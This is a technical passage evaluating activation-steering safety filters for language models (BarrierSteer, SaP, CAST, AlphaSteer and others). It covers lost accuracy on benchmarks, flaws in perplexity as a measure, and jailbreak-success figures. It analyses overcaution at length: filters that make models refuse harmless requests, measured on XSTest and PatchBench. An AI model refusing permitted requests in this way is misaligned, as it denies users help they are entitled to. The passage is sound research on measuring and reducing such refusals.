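| −4 (clearly dishonest) | 32 | 26 | 32 |
| −0.1 (just below the boundary) | 32 | 22.1 | 0.8 |
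| 3 (honest) | 32 | 0 | 0 |

All three move the clearly dishonest token by a similar amount. StTP moves the token that narrowly fails almost as far as the dishonest one, but StMP barely moves it.

A judge model, GPT-oss-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and separately for coherence, which covered fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance. MMLU accuracy without steering was 82.2%.

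| Trait | Steering | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | none | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| | SwFC | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| | StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| | StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |
| Compassion | none | 25 | 88 | 82.2 |
| | SwFC | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| | StTP | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| | StMP | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

With good instructions and no steering, the model scored 95 for coherence in the honesty test and 94 in the compassion test. The steered scores are only a little lower, partly because Herbster and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the well-instructed model's coherence, then chose the one with the highest trait score. This meant no method could score much below 85.

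The largest loss on MMLU is StTP's 16-point drop under honesty steering. Herbster and colleagues traced it to the way the classifier handled neutral text. The classifier had learned to separate honest from dishonest accounts of a mistake. Tokens from exam questions are neither, but on Llama they happened to fall below the classifier's boundary, so StTP treated them as dishonest. On Qwen3.6-27B, StTP lost at most 0.6 points under honesty steering, so the damage depended on where neutral text lay relative to each model's boundary.

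StTP lost 16 points and StMP only about 3, although both used the same boundary at the same layer and so flagged the same tokens in any given text. The difference must therefore come from how far each method moved those tokens, not from false alarms alone. If the neutral tokens lay just below the boundary, StMP would have moved them slightly and StTP a long way, as in the table of invented positions. The drawback of StMP's smaller shifts was that it restored less honesty than either alternative.

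In a game where impostors lie to the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because they say neither method measurably reduces capability. But StTP lowered this model's MMLU score, so some of the extra wins with StTP may have come from impostors playing worse.

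Open-ended tests gave a similar ranking. On MT-Bench, StMP stayed close to the unsteered model for both traits, while StTP declined under honesty steering and SwFC fell markedly at higher strengths. SwFC also lost to the unsteered model on AlpacaEval at the chosen settings.

A later experiment on toxic language shows that a coherence score can be a poor measure of usefulness. At α = 3, SwFC scored 90.5 for coherence, but the AlpacaEval judge preferred its answers to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. For StTP and StMP, that rate was between 44% and 53% at every strength tried. The coherence and AlpacaEval figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different prompts and slightly different layers, but a 6% win rate is still very low.

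Tests of single answers also miss damage that builds up over a conversation. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, SwFC's coherence declined from turn to turn. The share of repeated four-word sequences within each response rose from about 4% to 18%. StTP's repetition rose less, and StMP's stayed stable. At strengths of 4 and above, SwFC also lengthened single compassionate answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

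These figures come from steering both the prompt and the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, as SaP and BarrierSteer mainly do, coherence in the honesty tests rose by about 2 points, but each method they tested lost more than half of its honesty gain. A filter that acts only during the answer may need stronger corrections for the same effect.

### What perplexity misses

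Perplexity needs no judge and is cheap to compute, but a few invented probabilities show how easily bad text can get a good score.

| Text | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, 20 tokens | ten at 0.5, ten at 0.2 | 3.16 |
| Same answer with a wrong but equally likely number | the same | 3.16 |
| Stock refusal, 20 tokens | all at 0.8 | 1.25 |
| One phrase repeated, 20 tokens | four at 0.01, sixteen at 0.95 | 2.62 |
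| One phrase repeated, 100 tokens | four at 0.01, ninety-six at 0.95 | 1.26 |

A repeated phrase scores badly at first, but the scoring model can predict the rest once the pattern is established, so the score improves as the repetition continues. Refusals distort averages in the same way. If a filter made the model refuse one harmless question in five and left the other answers unchanged, average perplexity (taken over all tokens, with answers of equal length) would fall from 3.16 to 2.63, and the filter would appear to have improved the writing.

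A serious error can also be hard to detect from perplexity when the answer is long. If one token's probability drops from 0.2 to 0.0001, perplexity rises by 46% in a 20-token answer but by less than 3% in a 300-token one.

Perplexity also depends on which model scores the text. Suppose steering makes a model write "banana" over and over, each time with probability 0.9. If the steered model scores its own output, the perplexity is 1.1. If the unsteered model scores the same text and gives each word a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. If the scoring model isn't given the user's question, its score can't show whether a fluent paragraph answers it.

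Even with a sensible scoring model, perplexity can reflect an answer's content as well as its fluency. Herbster and colleagues used the unsteered model, instructed to behave well, to measure the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of the first 50 tokens of each answer. On Qwen3.6-27B, answers steered towards honesty with StTP and StMP had much higher cross-entropy than the well-instructed model's own answers, and about the same as the dishonest ones. The judge nevertheless rated all of them between 92 and 95 for coherence. A model told to be honest assigns a low probability to an evasive answer, however well written, so the score partly reflected what the answers said.

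Perplexity on fixed harmless text, such as the Wikipedia sentences in the DSAS comparison, can't show how errors accumulate. Suppose the filter moves 0.5% of the probability from sensible tokens to nonsensical ones at each step. Perplexity on fixed text rises by only 0.5%, because the model always predicts the next token from the human author's words. When the model samples its own 300-token answer, it has a 78% chance of producing at least one nonsensical token, and it predicts every later token from text that includes the error.

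Coherence ratings from a judge and repetition rates fill some of these gaps. A judge can recognise a loop or an irrelevant paragraph, but may rate a needless refusal as perfectly coherent. Repetition rates don't depend on a judge, but they should be compared with the unfiltered model's rates, because Herbster and colleagues found that repetition also grows in long conversations without steering.

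A more sensitive check compares the two models' predictions directly. At each point in the same text, let p(z) be the unfiltered model's probability for token z and q(z) the filtered model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_z p(z)\,\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they differ. If the unfiltered model gives "30" a probability of 0.9 and "24" a probability of 0.1, and the filter swaps them, D is 1.76. Perplexity from a separate scorer that finds both numbers equally plausible would not change at all.

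Divergence measures how much the filter changed the prediction, but not whether it made the prediction worse. The operator wants a large divergence on an attack that would succeed without the filter, so the measure is most useful on harmless prompts, where the filter should change nothing.

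## Accuracy on ordinary tasks

A changed prediction matters to the user only if it makes the answer worse. Tran and colleagues test for this mainly with MMLU and GSM8K. A filter can pass one and fail the other, because a multiple-choice answer in MMLU may depend on a single token, while a worked solution in GSM8K may depend on a hundred or more.

### One letter or a page of working

Suppose the slug-trap question were multiple choice, with the options A (24 grams), B (30 grams), C (60 grams) and D (300 grams). The model gives B a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.2. A correction that lowers B to 0.45 and raises A to 0.3 changes the prediction a good deal, but the score stays the same because B still has the highest probability.

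When the model has to write out its working, one slip at any step is enough to make the final answer wrong. Five beds at 400 ml need 2,000 ml, which is 10 batches of 200 ml, and 10 batches at 3 grams each need 30 grams. If a correction makes the model write "8 batches", the next line will probably be 8 × 3 = 24, which is the wrong answer even though the multiplication is right.

A rough formula shows how the damage compounds. If a problem takes k steps, and the filter spoils a share d of the steps that the model would have got right, accuracy falls from A to

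$$A' = A\,(1-d)^k.$$

With d = 10%, the model loses about a third of its correct answers on four-step problems and more than half on eight-step ones. On MMLU, the same damage would turn one in ten known answers into a guess, lowering a 70% score to 65.5%.

BarrierSteer's rule widens the difference between MMLU questions and worked solutions. When the strength α is low, the rule barely corrects the first token of an answer, so an MMLU question gets almost no correction if the evaluation follows the published algorithm and reads the answer from that token. In a worked solution, every later token can also receive the part of the correction that α doesn't control.

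### Four models, two tests

Tran and colleagues ran both tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard program for benchmarking language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column comes from the later version of their paper, which uses the default variant of BarrierSteer, with α = 0.01 for Qwen2 and 0.1 for the other models. The other columns come from the first version, which used the Top-2 variant.

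| Model | Test | No filter | Fixed vector added | Fixed direction removed | SaP | BarrierSteer, Top-2 | BarrierSteer, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 71.9 | 71.9 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| | GSM8K | 74.2 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | MMLU | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 63.1 |
| | GSM8K | 64.2 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
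| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 46.5 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| | GSM8K | 20.9 | 21.3 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 17.3 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | MMLU | 55.7 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 54.6 | 55.7 |
| | GSM8K | 24.9 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 9.7 | 13.0 |

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so a percentage point is about 13 problems. Gemma solved seven or eight fewer with the default BarrierSteer than without it, and its MMLU accuracy did not drop. It did about as well with SaP or the added vector.

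Removing a fixed direction from Gemma's hidden states was far more harmful. It lowered the model's score by 5.7 points on MMLU and 24.7 on GSM8K, a third of the GSM8K problems it had been solving. Similar damage per step could explain both losses. Gemma's margin over guessing on MMLU shrank by 12%, and the formula gives a loss of one third on four-step GSM8K problems if the edit spoils about 10% of steps. Four steps is only a guess at a typical problem, but the calculation shows how an edit that looks tolerable on a multiple-choice test can seriously damage written reasoning.

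Ministral lost about 1.7 points on each test with the default BarrierSteer. Accuracy varied by about as much between retrained barriers, with standard deviations of 2.0 points on MMLU and 2.5 on GSM8K, so the data don't establish that the loss is real. The two fixed-direction methods kept Ministral's accuracy within a point of the original, but they didn't reduce the success rate of static attacks, which stayed at 51% to 52%.

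Top-2 lowered Llama 2's GSM8K score by only 3.6 points, but this is a relative loss of 17% because the model solves just one problem in five. The spread between runs was 2.9 points. The default variant at α = 0.1 did not lower the score.

### Why did Qwen2 lose half its arithmetic?

Without a filter, Qwen2-1.5B solves 329 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. It solves about 171 with the default BarrierSteer, 167 with SaP, 164 with the added vector and 173 with the direction removed. Its MMLU score hardly changes with any of these filters.

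Tran and colleagues don't explain the drop. In the first version of their paper, they describe BarrierSteer's accuracy as nearly the same as the original models' and say that it preserves more usefulness than SaP on Qwen2. But in their table, BarrierSteer scores about one point lower than SaP on MMLU and three points lower on GSM8K.

ReFT-r1, another method that edits hidden states, largely avoided the drop. It learns a single-direction edit from example responses while the model itself stays fixed. Like the other methods, it works at layer 20, but Qwen2 still scores 22.9% on GSM8K with it. ReFT-r1 also cut the success rate of static attacks on Qwen2 from 23.9% to 4.2%.

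One possible explanation is the model's small size. Qwen2-1.5B has hidden states of 1,536 numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama 2 7B, so a shift may be more likely to disrupt a calculation. ReFT-r1 shows that an edit at layer 20 doesn't always have this effect, but it doesn't rule the explanation out. Its training rewards edits that keep the example responses probable, which could make them less disruptive to written text.

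Another possibility is that BarrierSteer does real damage at any strength. This is plausible because the part of its correction rule that α doesn't control could lower GSM8K accuracy even at the weakest setting without affecting MMLU. The strength sweep on Qwen2 fits this. But the same weak setting lowered Gemma's GSM8K accuracy by only 0.6 points and didn't lower Ministral's or Llama 2's, and the argument doesn't apply to SaP or to an added vector.

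The agreement between the four methods suggests a shared cause other than the interventions themselves. On Gemma, removing a direction lowered accuracy by 24.7 points, while adding one lowered it by 0.5. On Qwen2, the results of the same two operations differed by only nine problems. Adding the vector otherwise had little effect on Qwen2, leaving MMLU unchanged and reducing static attack success only from 23.9% to 19.1%. It would be surprising if such a mild intervention had halved the model's arithmetic accuracy, and more surprising if three quite different interventions had reduced it by the same amount.

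The original model may therefore have run under slightly different conditions from the filtered versions. The prompt template, the limit on answer length or the way the program handled several problems at once could have changed when the researchers switched on the code that edits hidden states, but this is conjecture. The grading could also be responsible, because a program has to find the final answer in free text. A grader that takes the last number in a response would extract 5 from "30 grams, enough for all 5 beds". If something in the set-up changed how Qwen2 words its last sentence, its score could halve even if its arithmetic did not change. ReFT-r1 would fit this account if it ran through separate code, but that is also a guess. Chen and colleagues' MMLU results for Qwen2 contain a smaller mismatch of the same kind.

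A shared effect of this sort seems the most likely main cause, though no published result settles the question. The researchers could settle it by running GSM8K with the filter's code installed but the correction switched off. A score near 25% would mean that the interventions cause the damage, and a score near 13% would mean that the set-up does. It would also help to know how often the grader found no usable number, and whether the four methods failed on the same problems, since a change of set-up should tend to cause the same failures in all four while different edits should cause partly different ones.

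BarrierSteer's effect on Qwen2's GSM8K score depends on which baseline is correct. If the baseline is about 13%, the filter does not lower the score at α = 0.01. If it is 24.9%, the filter cuts the score by about half at every setting worth using. The strongest setting, α = 1, lowers the score to 7.3% in either case, which is more than 40% below the lower baseline and about 70% below the higher one.

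### Wider tests on Gemma

Tran and colleagues ran four more benchmarks, but only on Gemma-2-9B, so they don't help explain the puzzling result on Qwen2. IFEval checks whether a response obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions and MT-Bench tests open-ended conversation, as described earlier. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The comparison includes Circuit Breaker, which trains a small add-on to the model so that harmful requests no longer produce their usual hidden states. MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and the rest are percentages.

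| Method | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.8 | 60.1 | 7.19 | 38.4 |
| Self Reminder | 75.3 | 61.9 | 7.14 | 35.4 |
| Circuit Breaker | 62.0 | 61.0 | 5.91 | 38.0 |
| Fixed vector added | 66.7 | 60.2 | 7.17 | 38.4 |
| Fixed direction removed | 33.1 | 55.4 | 4.96 | 37.9 |
| ReFT-r1 | 74.9 | 58.7 | 7.19 | 34.9 |
| SaP | 66.2 | 60.1 | 7.16 | 38.4 |
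| BarrierSteer | 64.9 | 60.6 | 7.15 | 38.2 |

BarrierSteer scored within one point of the original model on every test. Its largest loss was 0.95 points on IFEval, about twice the standard deviation between runs. SaP did slightly better on that test and about equally well on the others.

In the row for the removed direction, the GPQA score fell by half a point, or one question, while the IFEval score halved and the MT-Bench score fell by more than two points. Someone who tested only on GPQA's science questions would have approved an intervention that badly damaged the model's writing.

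Some differences between methods have little to do with ability. Self Reminder changes only the prompt, yet it raised the IFEval score by 9.5 points. A reminder not to write harmful content shouldn't make a model much better at keeping to a word limit, so IFEval is probably sensitive to the prompt's layout. Circuit Breaker's MT-Bench scores had a standard deviation of 2.15 points, so it must have done far more damage in some runs than in others.

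These are good results for BarrierSteer, but Gemma is a favourable model to test, since it tolerated strong corrections much better than Ministral or Qwen2. Those two models have no results on these four tests.

The tests also don't cover much of what people now use language models for. Code appears only as one category in MT-Bench. None of the benchmarks has the model call outside tools, where one wrong character in a command can make the action fail. None requires the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before they answer.

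A good GSM8K score doesn't rule out larger losses on longer reasoning. Gemma solved 0.8% fewer GSM8K problems with BarrierSteer than without it, a difference that could easily be noise. If the difference was real and the damage built up evenly over solutions of 150 tokens, the same rate of damage over 5,000 tokens would eliminate about 23% of the correct answers. This illustrates the risk and is not a forecast, because a model that checks its own work might catch many of the errors.

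### Steering towards refusal on safe questions

SaP and BarrierSteer are designed to leave harmless states unchanged. Experiments that steer on every input give some idea of how much a correction can reduce accuracy when a method changes a harmless state by mistake.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) amplified individual features linked to refusal, which should be more precise than pushing the whole state in one averaged direction. The model became more resistant to jailbreaks, including ones spread over several turns. But its performance fell across multiple benchmarks, even on safe inputs with no apparent connection to refusal.

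The paper suggests that the features behind refusal may be more entangled with general ability than researchers had assumed. If so, amplifying any of them would reduce accuracy somewhat. Alternatively, the amplification may have pushed hidden states further than later layers could handle. In either case, ordinary answers should suffer little if the filter leaves harmless prompts alone, as *AlphaSteer*'s mathematics scores showed.

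Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that the loss of accuracy from a constant push also depends on the model. They fine-tuned the base models of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate good answers. The second did the same with answers that included written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third, ORPO, is a form of preference training that shows the model a better and a worse answer to each prompt. They then added a fixed refusal direction to each model's hidden states at a strength α.

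To measure accuracy they used 200 MMLU questions from five subjects. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama.

| Strength α | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

With 200 questions, sampling error is about three points, so the unsteered ORPO model was hardly distinguishable from one that guessed. The scores at α = 10 are more informative. A model that had forgotten everything but still picked a letter would get about 25%, so a score of zero means that the model had stopped giving usable answers, either because it refused or because its text had broken down. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a collapse of coherence. The zero also implies that they graded what the model wrote. Just comparing the probabilities of the four letters would have given a score near 25% and might have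 missed most of the failure.

On Gemma, accuracy changed little as the steering strength α rose. It stayed between 53% and 55% for the version with supervised training, between 40% and 44% for the version trained with reasoning, and between 45% and 47% for the version trained with ORPO. Steering at α = 20 still lowered the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 points on the reasoning version and 8 points on the supervised version when applied at the layers where the refusal direction was largest.

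Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety and general ability overlap inside Llama and are separate inside Gemma. They may be right, but the same α may not push both models equally hard. Joad and colleagues needed a far higher strength on Gemma than on Llama, so the shared α may have been a smaller push on Gemma relative to the size of its hidden states. A fairer comparison would set each model's strength to give the same reduction in attacks and then compare accuracy.

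Qwen3-8B gave the clearest evidence of a trade-off between safety and accuracy within one model. On its supervised version, steering at the layers where the refusal direction was largest cut jailbreak success by 28.2 points, but MMLU accuracy collapsed. Steering at the layers with the most causal influence on refusal cut jailbreak success by 10.8 points and left MMLU accuracy relatively stable. SaP and BarrierSteer act at layer 20 in every model, so some of the apparent differences in how well models tolerate them could be due to the choice of layer.

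Steering can reduce false refusals without lowering accuracy. The ORPO version of Gemma refused 31.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. When Nguyen and colleagues reversed the vector to steer the model away from refusal, that fell to 20.4% at α = 20. Jailbreaks succeeded only slightly more often, and MMLU accuracy stayed between 45% and 47%. The training method affected false refusals more than steering did. Before any steering, the supervised version of Gemma refused 36.0% of the safe prompts and the version trained with reasoning refused 0.8%, although its MMLU accuracy was about 10 points lower.

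## Refusals of harmless requests

Nguyen and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma, and the one with the highest MMLU accuracy also refused the most harmless prompts. An accuracy score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will answer, so a filter's effect on refusals needs to be measured separately.

### How a filter turns an answer into a refusal

A mild correction can cause refusals mainly on requests that the model was already close to refusing. Suppose that, when asked the gardener's question about slugs, the model gives "You" a probability of 0.50 as the first word and "I'm", the start of an apology, a probability of 0.40. With greedy decoding, it writes "You". A correction that moves 0.06 from "You" to "I'm" makes "I'm" more probable, and the model refuses. If the question were about the capital of France, "I'm" might start at 0.001, and the same correction would not change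 the first word.

A correction might make the apology more likely for two reasons, both of which can be shown in a toy model with two numbers per hidden state. The first number measures how harmful the request is, and the second measures how strongly the language model is refusing.

BarrierSteer's training data contain only harmful requests. In the toy model, a harmful answer is (1, 0) and a refusal is (1, 1). The first number is the same in both, so a classifier can separate them only by the second, with a boundary at 0.5. A helpful answer to a harmless question is (0, 0), which falls on the unsafe side, and the shortest way across the boundary is towards refusal. Nothing in the training data penalises this, because every refusal there is correct.

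Adding harmless answers to the safe examples would let the classifier use both numbers. It could flag a state only if harm minus refusal exceeds 0.5, which would allow (0, 0) and still flag (1, 0). But a harmless question that sounds dangerous might sit at (0.6, 0), just outside the safe set. The shortest correction moves it to (0.55, 0.05), so half of the change is towards refusal. The boundary is now in a sensible place, but the direction of the correction causes the problem. BarrierSteer's real safe examples are more varied than the toy's, so its boundary is probably less one-sided.

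### Refusals on XSTest

Tran and colleagues ran each defence on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and used a judge model to score the responses. The table gives the percentage refused.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 28.0 | 20.4 | 41.6 | 27.6 |
| BarrierSteer | 32.0 | 21.0 | 43.4 | 29.4 |
| SaP | 33.3 | 15.6 | 38.7 | 29.5 |
| Fixed vector added | 31.2 | 17.2 | 41.6 | 32.0 |
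| Fixed direction removed | 43.2 | 17.2 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
| ReFT-r1 | 36.8 | 15.2 | 47.3 | 76.9 |
| Circuit Breaker | 34.5 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 26.5 |
| Self Reminder | 38.8 | 22.0 | 68.0 | 36.4 |

BarrierSteer raised false refusals on all four models, by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points, or roughly one to ten prompts. SaP raised them on Gemma and Qwen2 and lowered them on Ministral and Llama 2. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that BarrierSteer can increase false refusals, but point out that it avoids the most severe increases seen with the baselines.

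The results on Llama 2 support that claim best. Self Reminder and BarrierSteer both cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on the model from 72% to 2% or less, but Self Reminder raised the false refusal rate by 26 percentage points, while BarrierSteer raised it by less than two.

ReFT-r1 had the worst result in the table. It made Qwen2 refuse about three in four harmless prompts, yet nearly half of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. It also preserved most of Qwen2's arithmetic ability. ReFT-r1 learns by imitating example responses, so it may have copied refusals from the safe examples, but that wouldn't explain why it lowered refusals on Ministral.

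BarrierSteer's 0.6-point increase in refusals on Ministral may understate its effect. Five of the seven defences lowered that model's refusal rate to 15–17%, including the two fixed-direction methods, which had no effect on static attacks. BarrierSteer did the same at its two weakest strengths. If a difference in set-up caused this shared drop, as may have happened with Qwen2 on GSM8K, the fair baseline is about 16% and BarrierSteer added about five points. The Gemma result also depends on the setting, since the 32.0% matches the run at α = 0.1, while the rate at α = 0.01 was 35.0%.

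### What 250 prompts can detect

XSTest's prompts are a sample of all the harmless questions that sound dangerous. If a model would refuse a share p of such questions, the rate measured on n of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{250}} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

for unfiltered Gemma. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, from 22% to 34%, and so includes the 32% measured with BarrierSteer.

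The rise may still be real. The comparison used the same 250 prompts with and without the filter, so an unusually provocative set would raise both rates. The strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts changed outcome. Gemma refused 70 prompts without the filter and an average of 80 with it. That net change of ten could come from ten new refusals, or from 40 new refusals offset by 30 prompts that the model now answers.

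| Newly refused | Newly answered | Standard error of the change | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the filter had no net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.2 points | 0.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 2.2 points | 10% |
| 40 | 30 | 3.3 points | 28% |

The last column comes from treating each changed prompt as a coin toss, which is the idea behind McNemar's test. The first split would be strong evidence of harm and the third would be almost none, but both produce the same published refusal rates, so those rates alone can't distinguish them.

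Pairing also reduces the number of prompts an evaluator needs. Suppose a filter makes a model refuse 4% of prompts that it used to answer and answer 2% that it used to refuse. About 600 shared prompts are enough for the net two-point rise in refusals to equal two standard errors. If each condition had its own set of prompts and refusal rates were near 28%, each set would need about 4,000.

The spread between runs can't replace this calculation. Gemma's 32.0% has a standard deviation of only 0.44 points, but that measures variation between retrained barriers on the same prompts, so it doesn't show how much the rate would change with different prompts. Prompts of the same XSTest type also resemble one another, so the 250 provide less information than 250 unrelated prompts would.

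### Neighbours of a repaired failure

XSTest uses the same questions for every model. *PatchBench* instead starts from harmful requests that a particular model has answered, and tests how a steering method handles similar prompts.

It took 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets, cut them by hand to 15,314, and ran those on eight open models. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful responses and refusals, flagged 6,380 answers as harmful. A judge model ranked these answers by comparing them in pairs, and people reviewed the top 200 for each model and kept 50. Each of these 50 is therefore a confirmed case of that model giving a harmful answer that someone could act on.

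A language model, Mistral Large, then wrote 29 variations on each failure. Nineteen keep the harmful intent: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless: five keep the form of the original request but change its purpose, and five use its harmful words to ask something else.

The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts refused, counting the original prompt and its 19 variants. The preservation score is the percentage of benign neighbours not refused. For each model, these scores cover 1,000 harmful and 500 benign prompts.

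*PatchBench* tested AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, CAST and an always-on refusal vector on Qwen2.5 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each cell gives correction first and preservation second.

| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | Always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
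| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

The second table shows MMLU accuracy, with the change from the unsteered model in brackets. Each question came with five worked examples.

| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | Always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.49 | 61.61 (−4.88) | 63.99 (−2.50) | 45.68 (−20.81) | 63.05 (−3.44) |
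| Mistral 7B | 62.00 | 51.71 (−10.29) | 50.15 (−11.85) | 40.38 (−21.62) | 60.84 (−1.16) |
| Llama 8B | 68.28 | 65.78 (−2.50) | 62.47 (−5.81) | 62.09 (−6.20) | 68.21 (−0.07) |
| Gemma 4B | 58.40 | 48.21 (−10.20) | 54.40 (−4.00) | 41.20 (−17.20) | 57.88 (−0.52) |

CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points on Llama 8B and 0.52 points on Gemma 4B, but it lowered preservation by 26.3 and 22.0 points. This means Llama refused about 130 more of its 500 benign neighbours, and Gemma about 110 more. Someone who ran only MMLU would have concluded that CAST had almost no side effects.

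CAST's gate explains the difference. When the gate is closed, the model runs exactly as it would without steering, so its answers to exam questions that don't open the gate are unchanged. CAST and the always-on method use the same refusal vector at the same strength, so comparing them shows roughly how much damage the gate prevents. (CAST adds the vector only at layers after the gate, so its steering may be slightly weaker.) On Llama, the gate prevented about 99% of the MMLU loss but only 47% of the preservation loss. On Gemma, the figures were 97% and 69%. The gate separated harmful prompts from exam questions far better than from similar harmless ones.

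The opposite pattern occurs on Mistral, where AlphaSteer and AdaSteer reduce MMLU accuracy by more than ten points but preservation by less than four. A test of benign neighbours can miss serious damage too, so neither measure can replace the other.

The preservation losses on Llama and Gemma are too large to be sampling error. If the 500 neighbours were independent, CAST's preservation score on Llama would have a standard error of two points. If all ten neighbours of each failure behaved identically, there would effectively be 50 observations and the standard error would be 6.4 points, still far below the loss of 26.3 points.

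The validation set included separate benign neighbours of both kinds, and answering them counted for half of the score used to choose settings. Neglect of harmless prompts during tuning therefore can't explain the losses either.

### Words and forms that trigger refusals

*PatchBench* distinguishes lexical overblocking, where a harmless prompt is refused because it shares words with a harmful one, from structural overblocking, where it is refused because it has the same form as a harmful one.

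Suppose the original failure was a request for several ways to poison someone with household products. A lexical neighbour might be "Why is antifreeze poisonous to dogs?", and a structural one might be "Give five ways to clean a copper pan with household products, and list everything I need." A user would find a refusal of the second request baffling because it contains no alarming word.

The balance between structural and lexical losses depends on the method and the model. CAST's losses were mainly structural on Llama and mainly lexical on Gemma. AdaSteer had substantial lexical losses on Llama. The always-on vector caused heavy losses of both kinds on several models.

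With AlphaSteer, Llama stopped answering few of the harmless prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous requests, but many of those that share their structure. The two groups are the same size, so if the structural group accounted for the entire overall loss of 23.3 points, its own loss would be about 47 points. XSTest could easily fail to detect this, because its prompts share vocabulary with dangerous requests but are not matched to them in structure. In *AlphaSteer*'s own evaluation, the same Llama model answered 91.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, barely fewer than without steering. The two evaluations fitted the method to different data, which may explain part of the gap.

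How these methods are trained may encourage structural overblocking. CAST's gate, for example, is trained on pairs of harmful prompts and everyday instructions. If the harmful prompts tend to ask for numbered lists of materials and the everyday instructions don't, the form of a request helps to separate the two groups, and nothing in the training stops the gate from using it.

### How far to trust the preservation score

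Three annotators labelled 202 responses by hand, and WildGuard matched their majority verdict on 92.6% of them. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals the annotators found and wrongly counted 4 of the other 124 responses as refusals. *PatchBench* argues that this bias towards missing refusals affects all methods equally and so leaves their ranking intact. The ranking may well survive, but the error grows with the number of refusals. At these error rates, true refusal rates of 5% and 50% would appear as about 7% and 45%, so WildGuard would tend to understate the differences between methods.

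A more serious problem is that the preservation score counts any response other than a refusal as a success, even a garbled or wrong answer to the copper-pan question. AlphaSteer's 95.8% preservation on Mistral therefore shows only that the model kept responding. Its MMLU score fell by ten points, so some of those responses may have been worse.

The wording of the neighbours also affects the results. When GPT-4o wrote them instead of Mistral Large, CAST's preservation fell from 70.8% to 60.6% on Llama and from 76.8% to 66.4% on Gemma. The average ranking of the four methods stayed the same, but with differences of about ten points, CAST's losses are better read as a range of 20 to 40 points than as exact figures.

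A further test on Llama-4-Scout, a 109-billion-parameter model, reversed part of the ranking. The always-on vector preserved 94.5% of the benign neighbours, and AlphaSteer only 74.8%. But the vector also corrected less, at 62.5% against AlphaSteer's 79.7%. The chosen strength evidently had a milder effect on this model, so the high preservation isn't evidence that an always-on vector is more selective.

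*PatchBench* did not test any barrier or polytope filter. BarrierSteer and SaP might do better than CAST because they adapt the correction to each state, or worse because their HarmBench training data contain no harmless requests. The benchmark's code is public and could be used to test them, though garbled answers would need a separate check.

### A filter that reduces false refusals

Some researchers use activation steering to make a model refuse less. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, a paper published at the ACL conference in 2026, train a small network to give each hidden state a score called its energy. The method, Energy Landscape Steering (ELS), then moves the state in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

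$$h' = h - \eta\,\nabla E(h),$$

where η sets the size of the step. On Llama 3.1 8B, ELS takes three such steps per token at each of 15 layers.

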